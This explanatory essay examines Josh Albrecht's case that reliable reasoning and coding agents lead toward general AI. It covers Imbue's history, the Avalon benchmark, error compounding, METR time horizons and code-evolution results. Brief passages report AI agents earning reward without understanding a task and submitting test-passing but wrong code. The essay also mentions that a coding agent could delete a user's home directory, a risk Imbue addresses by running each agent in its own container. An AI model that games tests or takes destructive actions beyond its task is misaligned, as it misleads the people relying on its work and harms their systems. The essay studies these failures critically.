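# Josh Albrecht on reasoning and coding agents as the path toward general AI

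## Who is Josh Albrecht, and what does he argue?

Josh Albrecht is a programmer and AI researcher who co-founded Imbue, a company that builds AI agents, and serves as its chief technology officer. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, often many in a row, instead of only returning text. Since 2023, Albrecht and his co-founder, Kanjun Qiu, have argued that agents disappoint because they reason unreliably, that working with code is a way to fix this, and that developers should train models with agents in mind. Albrecht was still chief technology officer in November 2026, according to Imbue's *Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent* (2026), though by then the company had turned to coding tools that run on other firms' models.

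### The basic terms

If a kettle breaks a month after purchase, a chat assistant can write the complaint asking for a refund, but the owner still has to find the order number, paste the letter into the shop's form and book the courier. An agent would do those things itself. In *Full-stack approach for effective AI agents*, a May 2024 interview on Practical AI, Albrecht compared a chatbot whose text the user must carry elsewhere to "a better version of Google", and said the real promise lay in systems that act. Such systems also carry more risk, since an agent that can pay a bill can also empty a bank account.

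The model behind either product goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and so picks up how complaints, receipts and shop policies usually read. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand refund requests that people handled well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many refunds, gets a reward whenever the money arrives, and does more of what it did before each reward.

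Inference-time compute is the computation a model then uses on this particular kettle case, for instance by drafting five letters and comparing each with the shop's terms before sending one. Albrecht thinks agents can use more of it than chat assistants can. In *Imbue CTO Josh Albrecht on Creating AI Agents for Reasoning*, a late 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a chat user will not wait long for a somewhat better answer, while someone whose agent works overnight does not care how long it takes.

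### From startups back to research

Albrecht came to programming through video games. His father offered to pay for a new computer if he worked through a thousand-page book on C++, and he did, according to Imbue's *A new AI research lab*, which includes notes from an early podcast interview. At the University of Pittsburgh he planned to study computational neuroscience but joined an AI professor's research instead and published papers on machine translation. He liked the work but doubted that anyone would use it, so he left for startups. One offered anonymous web browsing. Another, CloudFab, began as a marketplace for 3D printing, then used machine learning to predict manufacturing costs, and was later acquired.

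Albrecht met Qiu, who worked at Dropbox, at a Berkeley conference in 2014. Konrad and Cai describe their partnership from then on in the Forbes article *AI Research Lab Imbue Nabs $200 Million To Build AI ‘Agents’*. Ember, a virtual-reality hardware company, never got going. Sourceress, which used machine learning to find job candidates who weren't job hunting, reached millions of dollars in sales before growth slowed. The founders closed it in late 2020 and returned about $4 million to investors. Qiu said in Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)* that Sourceress had taught them what it takes to make a product people can rely on, and that they "never really fully got there". Much of what Albrecht later said about agents starts from this difficulty of making a reliable product.

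He returned to research because of self-supervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in raw data without people labelling the right answers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that by 2019 he could see it working for images, sound and text. He and Qiu started a lab, Generally Intelligent, in 2021, according to AI Engineer's *Josh Albrecht*. It launched publicly in 2022 with over $20 million in hand and more than $100 million in conditional commitments. In a launch post addressed to the effective altruism community, Generally Intelligent presented itself as a safety-minded effort to understand neural networks.

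In September 2023 the lab raised $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion and renamed itself Imbue. Crypto billionaire Jed McCaleb's nonprofit, the Astera Institute, led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested. Imbue had about 20 employees, no product, and access to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Several investors told Konrad and Cai anonymously that they doubted the team's credentials to run a serious research lab. McCaleb said a private demonstration had persuaded him.

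Albrecht later explained that the demonstration used questions from ANLI, a dataset that pairs short passages with statements people wrote to trick language models. The model must decide whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. If a passage credits a song to two writers and the statement credits it to only one of them, a model tends to call the statement true because that writer's name appears in the passage. Imbue's system broke the question into smaller ones, such as who all the writers were, and then combined the answers. Albrecht said this did much better, but he gave no figures and the team never published the result. He noted that academic papers later described similar techniques.

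### Avalon and the turn away from reinforcement learning alone

Before this, the lab had pursued reinforcement learning. Albrecht thought the field lacked tests in which curiosity and exploration would help, so his team built Avalon, a simulated world of islands, fruit trees and predators. An Avalon agent has a head and two hands, and sees a coarse image of 96 by 96 pixels with depth information. Its energy rises when it eats and drops when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. The reward at each step is the change in energy, and the episode ends when energy reaches zero.

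*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 tasks that all use this one reward and differ in the worlds generated for them. The "climb" generator places food where agents must climb to reach it, and the "bridge" generator puts a chasm in the way. Sixteen basic tasks each call for a single main skill, while four composite tasks (navigate, find, gather and survive) require several in sequence. In the main experiment, the agents trained only on the basic tasks and first encountered the composite tasks during testing.

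Speed mattered a great deal because reinforcement learning requires large amounts of experience. Avalon simulates about 7,000 steps a second, compared with fewer than 50 for two earlier research environments based on Minecraft. Simulating a training run of 50 million steps takes about two hours in Avalon and more than eleven days in the Minecraft environments, not counting the time for learning itself.

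For comparison, 32 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets played the 1,000 test worlds for about 215 hours. On the scale below, 1 is the average human score and 0 is that of an agent acting at random. PPO, DreamerV2 and IMPALA were standard learning algorithms of the time.

| Task | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
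| Climb | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Open (doors) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Throw | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 16 basic tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Average of 4 composite tasks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The agents could pick up food next to them but did little else well. They almost always failed at tasks that required chaining skills together, and ten times as much training barely helped. Even these scores depended on a curriculum, which made a task slightly harder after each success and slightly easier after each failure. Without it, the agents scored no better than chance, because they almost never came across food in a hard world and so almost never received a reward to learn from.

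The results on transfer were more encouraging. Agents trained on one task at a time could not learn "climb", "descend" or "avoid", but agents trained on many tasks together partly mastered all three. Agents trained only on the basic tasks also did at least as well on the composite tasks as agents that had practised those tasks.

Albrecht retells how the agents learned to get through doors, some of which have bars and complicated locks, by "bouncing next to the door and jiggling things until it finally succeeds". Albrecht and colleagues describe the trick more exactly, saying that the agent grabbed the latch and jumped, which lifted the latch. The anecdote makes the agents sound more capable than the table does, since they scored between 6 and 13 percent of the human average on the door task. But it also shows that an agent can earn a reward without understanding how a latch works, which the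 scores can't show.

Albrecht concludes from this that people succeed at difficult things mostly by planning, anticipating and reasoning. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "you don't try getting a PhD 10,000 times" and then decide to do more of whatever worked. After submitting the paper, his team began adding language and multiple agents to Avalon and found that hard tasks became much easier once an agent had plans or higher-level actions. The lab therefore moved to coding, reasoning, and tasks in a browser or on a desktop. Qiu gave Latent Space a second reason for the move, from the user's point of view. She wanted to see why an agent had done something and to correct it midway, but an agent trained purely by reward doesn't produce an explanation in words. She also credited SayCan, a robotics project that did the robots' reasoning in natural language.

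Avalon shows that three algorithms, trained from scratch, failed at long tasks within a fixed amount of experience. The paper tests no agent that plans in language, so the comparison that changed the lab's direction rests on Albrecht's account of later, informal work. The PhD remark is also a weaker argument against reinforcement learning in general than it sounds. A pretrained model starts with prior learning, much as a doctoral student starts with twenty-odd years of it, so its first attempts are not random and it may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts. Albrecht considers reinforcement learning good for low-level behaviour, such as working out which button to click, and calls it complementary to planning.

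### The argument in three claims

Albrecht's resulting position has three parts, the first of which is that reasoning is the bottleneck. The most direct statement of this, that reasoning is "the primary blocker to effective AI agents", comes from Imbue's 2023 funding announcement, so it is the company's statement. VentureBeat attributed nearly the same words to Qiu that year. Albrecht more often talks about robustness. He told Practical AI that the main obstacle for people building agents is getting them to be correct all the time, and he uses "reasoning" to include a system's ability to judge whether its own output is right. When pressed for a definition, he called reasoning a set of heuristics, skills or ways of transforming information. It includes working out from a few clues which of three children has the red object, but not recalling how many people live in Tunisia, which is knowledge.

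The second part of the argument is that code is the route, because Imbue believes that training on code improves a model's reasoning and that writing code is an effective way for an agent to act on a computer. The third part is that models should be trained for agents. Imbue planned to pretrain its own models on data chosen to reinforce good reasoning, which Albrecht called a different bet from the very large models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

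Some of these claims could be true and others false. Reasoning could be the obstacle even if code is a poor way to overcome it, and a small company's specialised models could lose to bigger general ones even if the company had diagnosed the problem correctly.

### What he has said about general AI

Albrecht thinks work on reasoning and coding agents leads to general AI gradually, as agents get better at reasoning and so become useful for more things. He does not claim in his interviews that reasoning and code are *the* path to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

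In an interview from about 2021, with notes on Imbue's site, Albrecht defined general intelligence as the ability to solve a broader range of tasks without a machine-learning engineer adjusting the system for each one. He said AGI would mean that 90 percent of the economically valuable tasks people do now could be done for less than a million dollars of engineering cost. He put the chance of that within 10 to 20 years at 60 to 70 percent. The lab was then working on simulated environments and computer vision, so this cannot have been a forecast about coding agents.

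*Introducing Generally Intelligent*, Imbue's 2022 launch post, gave the company's goal as "generally capable AI agents with human-like intelligence". The funding announcement a year later described "robust, reliable general-purpose agents that we use every day", which is much closer to a product description. It also treated coding agents as a means of improving agents more generally.

The statement closest to describing a path toward general AI dates from November 2023, when both Imbue founders appeared on the podcast episode No Priors' *AI Agents That Reason and Code* (2023). One of them said that agents at the time were very specific and that, as they get better at reasoning and using a computer, "they become more general". The same founder denied that any single technology was missing. Imbue's *Developing agents that can reason and code* includes the passage without identifying the speaker,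 so it is safest to treat it as a shared view. It fits what Albrecht said elsewhere under his own name when asked whether general systems would ever have truly novel insights. He expected these to come as reasoning improved, without a separate breakthrough.

Some of Albrecht's other remarks weaken the stronger claim. In late 2023 he said that language models learn odd statistical features of text that often don't correspond to reality, and that better models of the world would require a larger change in how the systems work. He expected video and other kinds of data to help. Imbue had also found that "ridiculously small" models could do very well on logic puzzles like the one about the red object while remaining hopeless at everything else, so a model can be good at one kind of reasoning without being general. In 2024 he described a general assistant as far harder to build than an agent with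 a narrow job. Imbue's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2025) reports that by January 2025 he was arguing against fully hands-off systems and for software agents whose work engineers and domain experts continuously guide or validate.

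## Is unreliable reasoning what holds agents back?

Albrecht's case starts with how errors compound over many steps. In his late 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a system with 80 percent accuracy is "fairly likely to fail" when it does ten things in a row, and that longer sequences need 90, 99 or 99.9 percent. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task needs all n steps to succeed, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

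| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that needs ten steps to get a refund for a broken kettle, and gets each step right 80 percent of the time, would succeed about one time in nine. Raising its accuracy per step from 90 to 99 percent would raise its success rate from about one in three to nine in ten, though a user of a chat assistant might barely notice the same improvement. Albrecht told Practical AI in May 2024 that developers could quickly build something that was right 60 to 80 percent of the time, but that getting from there to 99.99 percent took a lot of work.

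The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, though he didn't state either assumption. Suppose an agent handles eight shops out of ten perfectly and gets every step wrong at the other two. Its success per step is still 80 percent, but it completes 80 percent of refunds instead of the 11 percent the formula predicts. An agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes also beats the prediction.

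### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long people needed for 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. It used the results to estimate each agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes half the time.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life H, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time.

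Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. By Ord's formula, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. For this model, the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15, and a 99 percent horizon of under a minute.

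Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply 6 percent success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20 percent. Better recovery from mistakes would explain this, but so would a mix of stronger and weaker people, as Ord acknowledged.

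The constant rate has since become hard to defend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 percent horizons that are a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50 percent ones, a steeper drop than Ord's formula allows. By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that this doesn't follow from the curves either. If some tasks have a higher failure rate per minute than others, the average rate over all tasks can appear to fall even when the rate within each task is constant.

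Zhao therefore turns to repeated runs of the same task. If agents fail at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so requiring two successes should halve the horizon. For five frontier models in the older of two METR data releases, the horizon shrank by less than half. That could mean failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or only that human working time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

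*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that rises over an agent's steps, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with compounding. It gives an average reliability of 61 percent per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps, while multiplying the average across eight steps would give 2 percent.

A simpler finding is stronger evidence against Albrecht's multiplication. Zhao cites work by Nguyen and Fithian showing that an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60 percent of cases. An agent's success seems to depend more on whether it can do the task at all than on a fixed chance of error at each step.

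*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model closer to this picture. It treats each attempt as a contest between the agent's strength and the task's difficulty, much as chess ratings do for two players. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of H completes a task of length t with probability H/(H + t). The 80 percent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of it. The 80 percent figure is very close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

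Albrecht's practical conclusion still holds, because under either model agents can reach very high reliability only on much shorter tasks. But the new model is inconsistent with the assumption that the failures are scattered mistakes, and this affects which remedies should work.

### What Albrecht thought was wrong with the models of 2023

Albrecht admitted that the field lacked good terms for separating reasoning, which he saw as a set of skills, from knowledge. He complained that the models of the time got right answers from odd statistical features of text, so small changes could break them.

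Albrecht gave an example from Python, where `print` displays something and `len` gives its length. If a program swapped the two names, `len("kettle")` would display the word and `print("kettle")` would give 6. A programmer would find this strange but keep working. Citing other people's experiments, Albrecht said that language models became "absolutely garbage" at such programs because they had never seen `print` where `len` should be.

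He also said that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn at best modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, and so can't apply what they learn to longer numbers. But he then described a friend's paper in which extra markers in the input led a transformer to learn the ordinary method of addition, which did work on longer numbers. The failure therefore came at least partly from how the training data presented the digits. Imbue's tiny puzzle-solving models had a different limit, which was that their skill didn't transfer to other tasks.

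These examples are out of date. By late 2026 the leading models could write long mathematical proofs that computers checked line by line. Such a proof introduces its own definitions, and the model has to follow them even when the words usually mean something else. The swapped functions tested a similar ability. So a general inability to handle symbols can't be what holds current agents back.

### The ethics experiment

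Albrecht's most detailed published evidence of brittle reasoning concerns moral judgements. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) gave GPT-3 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, most of them one sentence long, and had it label the speaker's action as wrong or not wrong. The standard prompt contained 32 labelled examples picked at random. The team instead favoured examples that shared important words with the scenario being judged, and sampled several predictions when the model was uncertain.

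| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 92.5% |
| Human crowd workers | 93.7% |
| GPT-3, similar examples | 94.5% |

After beating the human average, the team looked for rewordings that would make GPT-3 fail. It misjudged a scenario about driving home drunk when the speaker added that they had driven slowly and carefully, and another when pouring hot coffee into a cup became dumping burning hot coffee into it. Most of the rewordings took minutes to write, and new human raters confirmed that they left the meaning and the right answer largely unchanged. On some scenarios, larger versions of GPT-3 were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones. In preliminary tests, asking the model to reason step by step didn't raise its accuracy.

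The model also made different kinds of mistakes than people did. Fifty-nine percent of its mistakes were on scenarios where no human had disagreed with the official label, such as one about packing a dog into a suitcase.

The rewordings are selected examples written by people looking for weak spots, so they don't measure how often ordinary wording would cause the model to make mistakes. Still, they show that a benchmark score can be a poor estimate of p. An agent has to handle requests and web pages worded by other people, some of whom may want to fool it.

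In a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right, but still judged that one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, was a safe place to poke. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025, which reached 92 to 96 percent on ETHICS with their best prompts. They then made small edits to 200 scenarios, and half of the edits should have changed the answer. With the prompts that held up best, the models mostly lost 2 to 5 percentage points. This test is easier than the 2022 one because nobody designed the edits to fool a particular model.

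Smaller models can still miss a change of meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves at 2.56 on a moral scale, and someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children at −0.32. GPT-4o-mini rated the two nearly the same, at 3.7 and 3.81.

### Smaller questions and more computation

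Albrecht's favoured remedy was to break a question into parts, as in the ANLI demonstration that helped Imbue raise its money. The demonstration used a mix of Imbue's own models, open models and commercial ones, and GPT-4 wasn't always the best choice. He thought asking better questions this way offered larger gains than many other techniques.

By his own arithmetic, splitting a question into parts can lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, and the team splits it into five parts that must all be right, the model has to get each part right more than 93 percent of the time for the split to help. That is plausible for ANLI, since listing a song's writers is much easier than answering a question that someone wrote to trick the model. It is less obvious for a task whose parts are as hard as the whole.

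His other remedy was inference-time compute. A system can, for example, answer the same question many times and keep the most common answer. With five independent attempts, each right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. Over ten steps, voting at each one raises the chance of success from 11 to 55 percent. But the attempts have to be independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. METR's repeated runs were nearly unanimous, which suggests that attempts often aren't independent.

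Later models confirmed that thinking for longer helps. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Its score rose to 83 percent when it took the most common of 64 answers. Albrecht was right about the direction a year earlier but less right about the method, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason this way, and he had valued reinforcement learning mostly for low-level behaviour.

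Imbue's own tests from 2024 suggest the same thing. GPT-4o did badly on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, when it had to answer without showing its work. The commercial models also scored only 70 to 75 percent at predicting the output of short programs, which people could do almost perfectly with a scratchpad.

### Ambiguous requests

Albrecht himself gave the best reason to doubt that reasoning is the main obstacle. He told Practical AI that most failures in Imbue's evaluation data came from underspecification, where the person asking hadn't decided what they wanted, rather than from the model "messing it up fundamentally". For example, someone who tells an agent to sort out a broken kettle may want a refund, a replacement or a repair, and the agent could pick the wrong one even if it carries out every step correctly.

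The month after that interview, Imbue published figures that support him. *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes how the company cleaned 11 public sets of multiple-choice questions, including ANLI and ETHICS, while evaluating its own model. Ten people answered each question in a sample, rated their confidence and marked which of 13 faults the question had, such as ambiguity. Imbue used the resulting 450,000 judgements to train a model to recognise bad questions, then used that model to filter out 4.2 percent of the public questions. All six models that Imbue tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were nearly perfect on the unambiguous questions in several of the datasets.

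Three things weaken this evidence somewhat. The filter told better questions from worse ones only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Imbue looked for wrong answer keys among the questions that most models were marked as failing, and corrected 179 of them in the public sets. This search would have missed wrong keys that matched the models' answers, so it tends to raise scores. Finally, a person could answer the questions quickly, so near-perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on a task that takes a day.

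Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the 2023 account. If models already reasoned almost perfectly about short, clear questions in mid-2024, unreliable reasoning in that narrow sense can't have been the main problem with agents. There was a hint of this two years earlier in the ethics experiment, where the largest cause of human "errors", at 44 percent, was that people had made different assumptions about the scenario.

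Albrecht replies that noticing an ambiguity is itself something a model has to do well. In Latent Space's *State of the Art*, a June 2024 interview, he called detecting ambiguity and uncertainty a hard and important problem. He said he would accept a coding agent whose code failed somewhat more often if it always told him when it was unsure. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* likewise lists identifying ambiguity among the foundations for reliable agents. Imbue had already included dealing with uncertainty and asking questions in its account of robust reasoning in 2023, so it did not invent this definition to escape the objection. METR's observations also support Albrecht's reply. When its researchers read through failed runs, they found that agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback, or where they had to look for relevant information.

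The reply works for the kettle, where a competent agent would ask before sending anything, but less well when the user doesn't yet know the answer. Albrecht described getting exactly the code he had asked for and only then realising that it was a bad idea. More reasoning by the model can't remove that problem, though showing the user something early might. The broad definition also makes the original claim easier to defend but less informative, because almost any failure other than a missing fact or a broken tool can count as a failure of reasoning.

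### The forecast

In late 2023 Albrecht expected systems to become "a lot better at doing longer term things" over the next year or two, and he expected much of the progress toward 99 or 99.9 percent per step to happen in that time. He did not expect better models of the world within a year.

The first part came true. METR found that the 50 percent time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025. At that rate, three more doublings would bring the horizon to about eight hours by November 2026. By then, the leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

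Reliability is harder to judge. The length of tasks that agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew as fast as the length they could complete half the time, but METR had too few tasks to measure 95 percent reliability with confidence. Under Ord's formula, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes. Ord also calculated that, at METR's rate of improvement, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50 percent. Albrecht's figures were for single steps and Ord's are for whole tasks, so they don't directly conflict. For example, if an agent completes an hour-long task half the time, and the task has ten equal steps, it already gets each step right about 93 percent of the time.

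Albrecht had also predicted a "weird world" in which these systems worked roughly as people would expect. METR's time horizons aren't enough to tell whether that happened. As Ord points out, a program could grade every task in METR's 2025 suite, no task involved other agents, and the limits on resources were loose.

Much ordinary work has no such automatic score, so an agent has to judge whether its own result is good. Albrecht counts that ability as part of reasoning, and time horizons measure it only indirectly. If reasoning is defined that broadly, unreliable reasoning could still be what holds agents back, even though they can now solve far harder problems than the ones he used to make his case.

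## Can writing and checking code make reasoning reliable?

In its 2023 funding announcement, Imbue gave several reasons for starting with code, and Albrecht has since added to them. Training on code is supposed to make a model reason better in general, though this reason has the weakest evidence. Tests show objectively whether a program works, so researchers can tell whether a change to a model helped. Code also lets an agent do things nobody has built a tool for, and an agent that writes code can improve its own prompts and parts.

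### Does training on code improve reasoning?

Imbue wrote that models trained without code seem to reason poorly. It found this surprising and guessed that code is one of the few kinds of online text in which people spell out their reasoning. For example, a program that handles refunds has to specify what happens when the receipt is missing, while a shop's web page may omit this.

Testing this requires models that differ only in their training data. For the 2024 paper *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained such models. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent compared with training on text alone, enough to lift a score of 50 to about 54. Coding performance rose twelvefold. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

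Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen reported more mixed results that year in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Pretraining on more code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but it hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or world knowledge. Aryabumi's team, by contrast, had found a small gain in knowledge.

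Researchers later tested whether training a model on mathematics or code improves it in other subjects. In their 2025 paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had gained little in other subjects. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved it in other subjects too, but fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it worse at them. Also in 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on six kinds of task. Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other kinds of task, but for logic puzzles, simulation and tables they mostly improved only when trained on the same kind of task.

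So Imbue was right that code helps, but the gains outside coding are modest and depend on how developers train the model.

### Acting through code

The claim about action has held up better. Imbue gives the example of an agent that has to pull information out of a table. The agent is much more likely to satisfy the user if it writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, than if it tries to assemble the information without code. If a shop wants to know how many kettles customers returned within a month of sale, a model that reads 40,000 order records one by one could easily miscount. If the model writes a query of a few lines instead, the database does the counting, and the shop can read the query to see what was counted.

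Many agents in 2024 chose from a fixed list of tools, such as web search or email. When a host on Latent Space mentioned that the limit had grown to 128 tools, Albrecht replied that an agent that writes code well has far more, because calling a tool is just calling a function. It could also write an interface for a service that doesn't offer one. He told Practical AI that such agents could do things "you never intended or programmed in the first place".

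He meant this as an advantage, but it is also the main danger. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks and the other guest on Latent Space, said that a company sometimes wants its model to make only SQL calls. Albrecht's solution is to isolate agents. He said in *Show HN*, posted on Hacker News as thejash, that the coding agent Claude Code could delete a user's home directory, and that Imbue's Sculptor avoids this by running each agent in a separate container.

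### Agents that improve their own parts

In late 2023 Albrecht told The Cognitive Revolution that most new code would end up "in the inner loop of these agents", where it would tune prompts, choose examples and break down problems. He cited two projects from the researcher Jim Fan's group. In Eureka, a language model wrote the reward function for a reinforcement-learning agent, and in Voyager, a language model wrote small reusable programs for playing Minecraft.

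Imbue later built a tool of this kind and described it in *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* (2026). A language model proposes a change to a program, and the tool runs the new version and scores it. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to be used as starting points for further changes, so a bad change does little harm. The tool shows the model failures from one set of data but scores programs on another, which discourages fixes that work only for those failures. Imbue first used the tool on Vet, its program for checking the work of coding agents.

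Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each candidate solution is a Python function that turns one grid into another.

| Model | Alone | With code evolution | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
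| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

These gains combine the effect of code with that of up to 16 rounds of feedback, and the feedback may matter more. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a leading entry that replaced Python programs with English instructions. Imbue also tried using English alone, but it cost much more and didn't significantly improve accuracy. The code and English approaches both check each attempt against example grids with known answers, and this check takes little computation when the attempt is a program.

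In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) also fine-tuned the model on its own search attempts, so the search improves the model as well as the program.

Albrecht was already wary of this sort of test in 2024, when he told Latent Space that a team could spend a long time getting good at abstract puzzles without making general progress. He said the same of very hard coding competitions, which can produce a model that wins contests but isn't much use in a programmer's daily work. He did think such puzzles were useful as a scientific tool, and Imbue's result is best read as an example of that use.

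### How much a checker helps

Suppose an agent gets a step right 80 percent of the time, and a checker catches 90 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and rejects the other 18. If the agent retries every rejected step, and each retry is independent with the same odds, 80 out of 82 accepted answers are right, or 97.6 percent. Ten steps in a row succeed about 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without the checker.

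This takes only about 1.2 attempts per step, plus the checking. The five-way vote in the previous section needed five attempts per step and reached 55 percent.

But METR's runs suggest that retries often repeat the same mistake. The table below keeps the first attempt's chance of being right at 80 percent and changes only the chance that a retry is right.

| Chance that a retry is right | Accepted step is right | Ten steps in a row are right |
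|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.6% | 78% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 69% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 48% |
| 0% | 80.0% | 11% |

In the last row, the checker doesn't help. It misses one in ten wrong answers, so an agent that keeps submitting them eventually gets one accepted. The agent would do better to stop at the first rejection and ask for help. It would then finish only 14 percent of ten-step tasks by itself, but 78 percent of those would be right, and the user would know which tasks needed attention.

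This complicates some advice in *Beyond the Prototype* (Albrecht, 2025), a talk at a conference for AI engineers in June 2025. Albrecht said that agents fix problems easily once they know what went wrong, and that even trying "a hundred times with a different agent" works quite well. If any attempt succeeds, the user can take that one. Switching agents makes repeated mistakes less likely. But if a task is so hard that only one attempt in a hundred is right, the same checker would accept that attempt along with about ten wrong ones, and the user couldn't tell which was right.

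False alarms are a separate problem. Albrecht told Practical AI that he had asked a model whether a line of code had a bug, and it correctly said yes. When he asked about a line without a bug, it said yes again. A checker that always says yes catches every error but is useless, because it also rejects every correct answer. If a checker rejected half of the right answers, the agent in the example would need 2.4 attempts per step, and its accepted answers would be right 95.2 percent of the time.

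### Passing the tests and being right

Tests are the usual way to check code, and Albrecht has pointed out how much they can miss. He told Latent Space that his team had read a paper on AI agents whose appendix gave two examples of success. Both solutions had passed the tests but were wrong. One converted text to ASCII, a basic character set without accented letters, which dropped cases that would have mattered in a real product. A shop's refund program with this fault could pass every test that used the name Smith but fail for a customer called Zoë.

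Imbue had the same problem with ARC-AGI-2, where infinitely many programs can fit the examples but produce different outputs for a new grid. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern on its left. The new grids include a yellow line that stops partway and a green one with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line solves every example but fails on these. Imbue therefore based 10 percent of each program's score on its simplicity and a model's estimate of how well it would work on new grids.

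METR has measured the gap in ordinary software. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted that figure because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had accepted.

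Some of these rejections concerned style, so half is not an error rate. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a user who merges whatever passes would accept a lot of code that the people responsible for it don't want.

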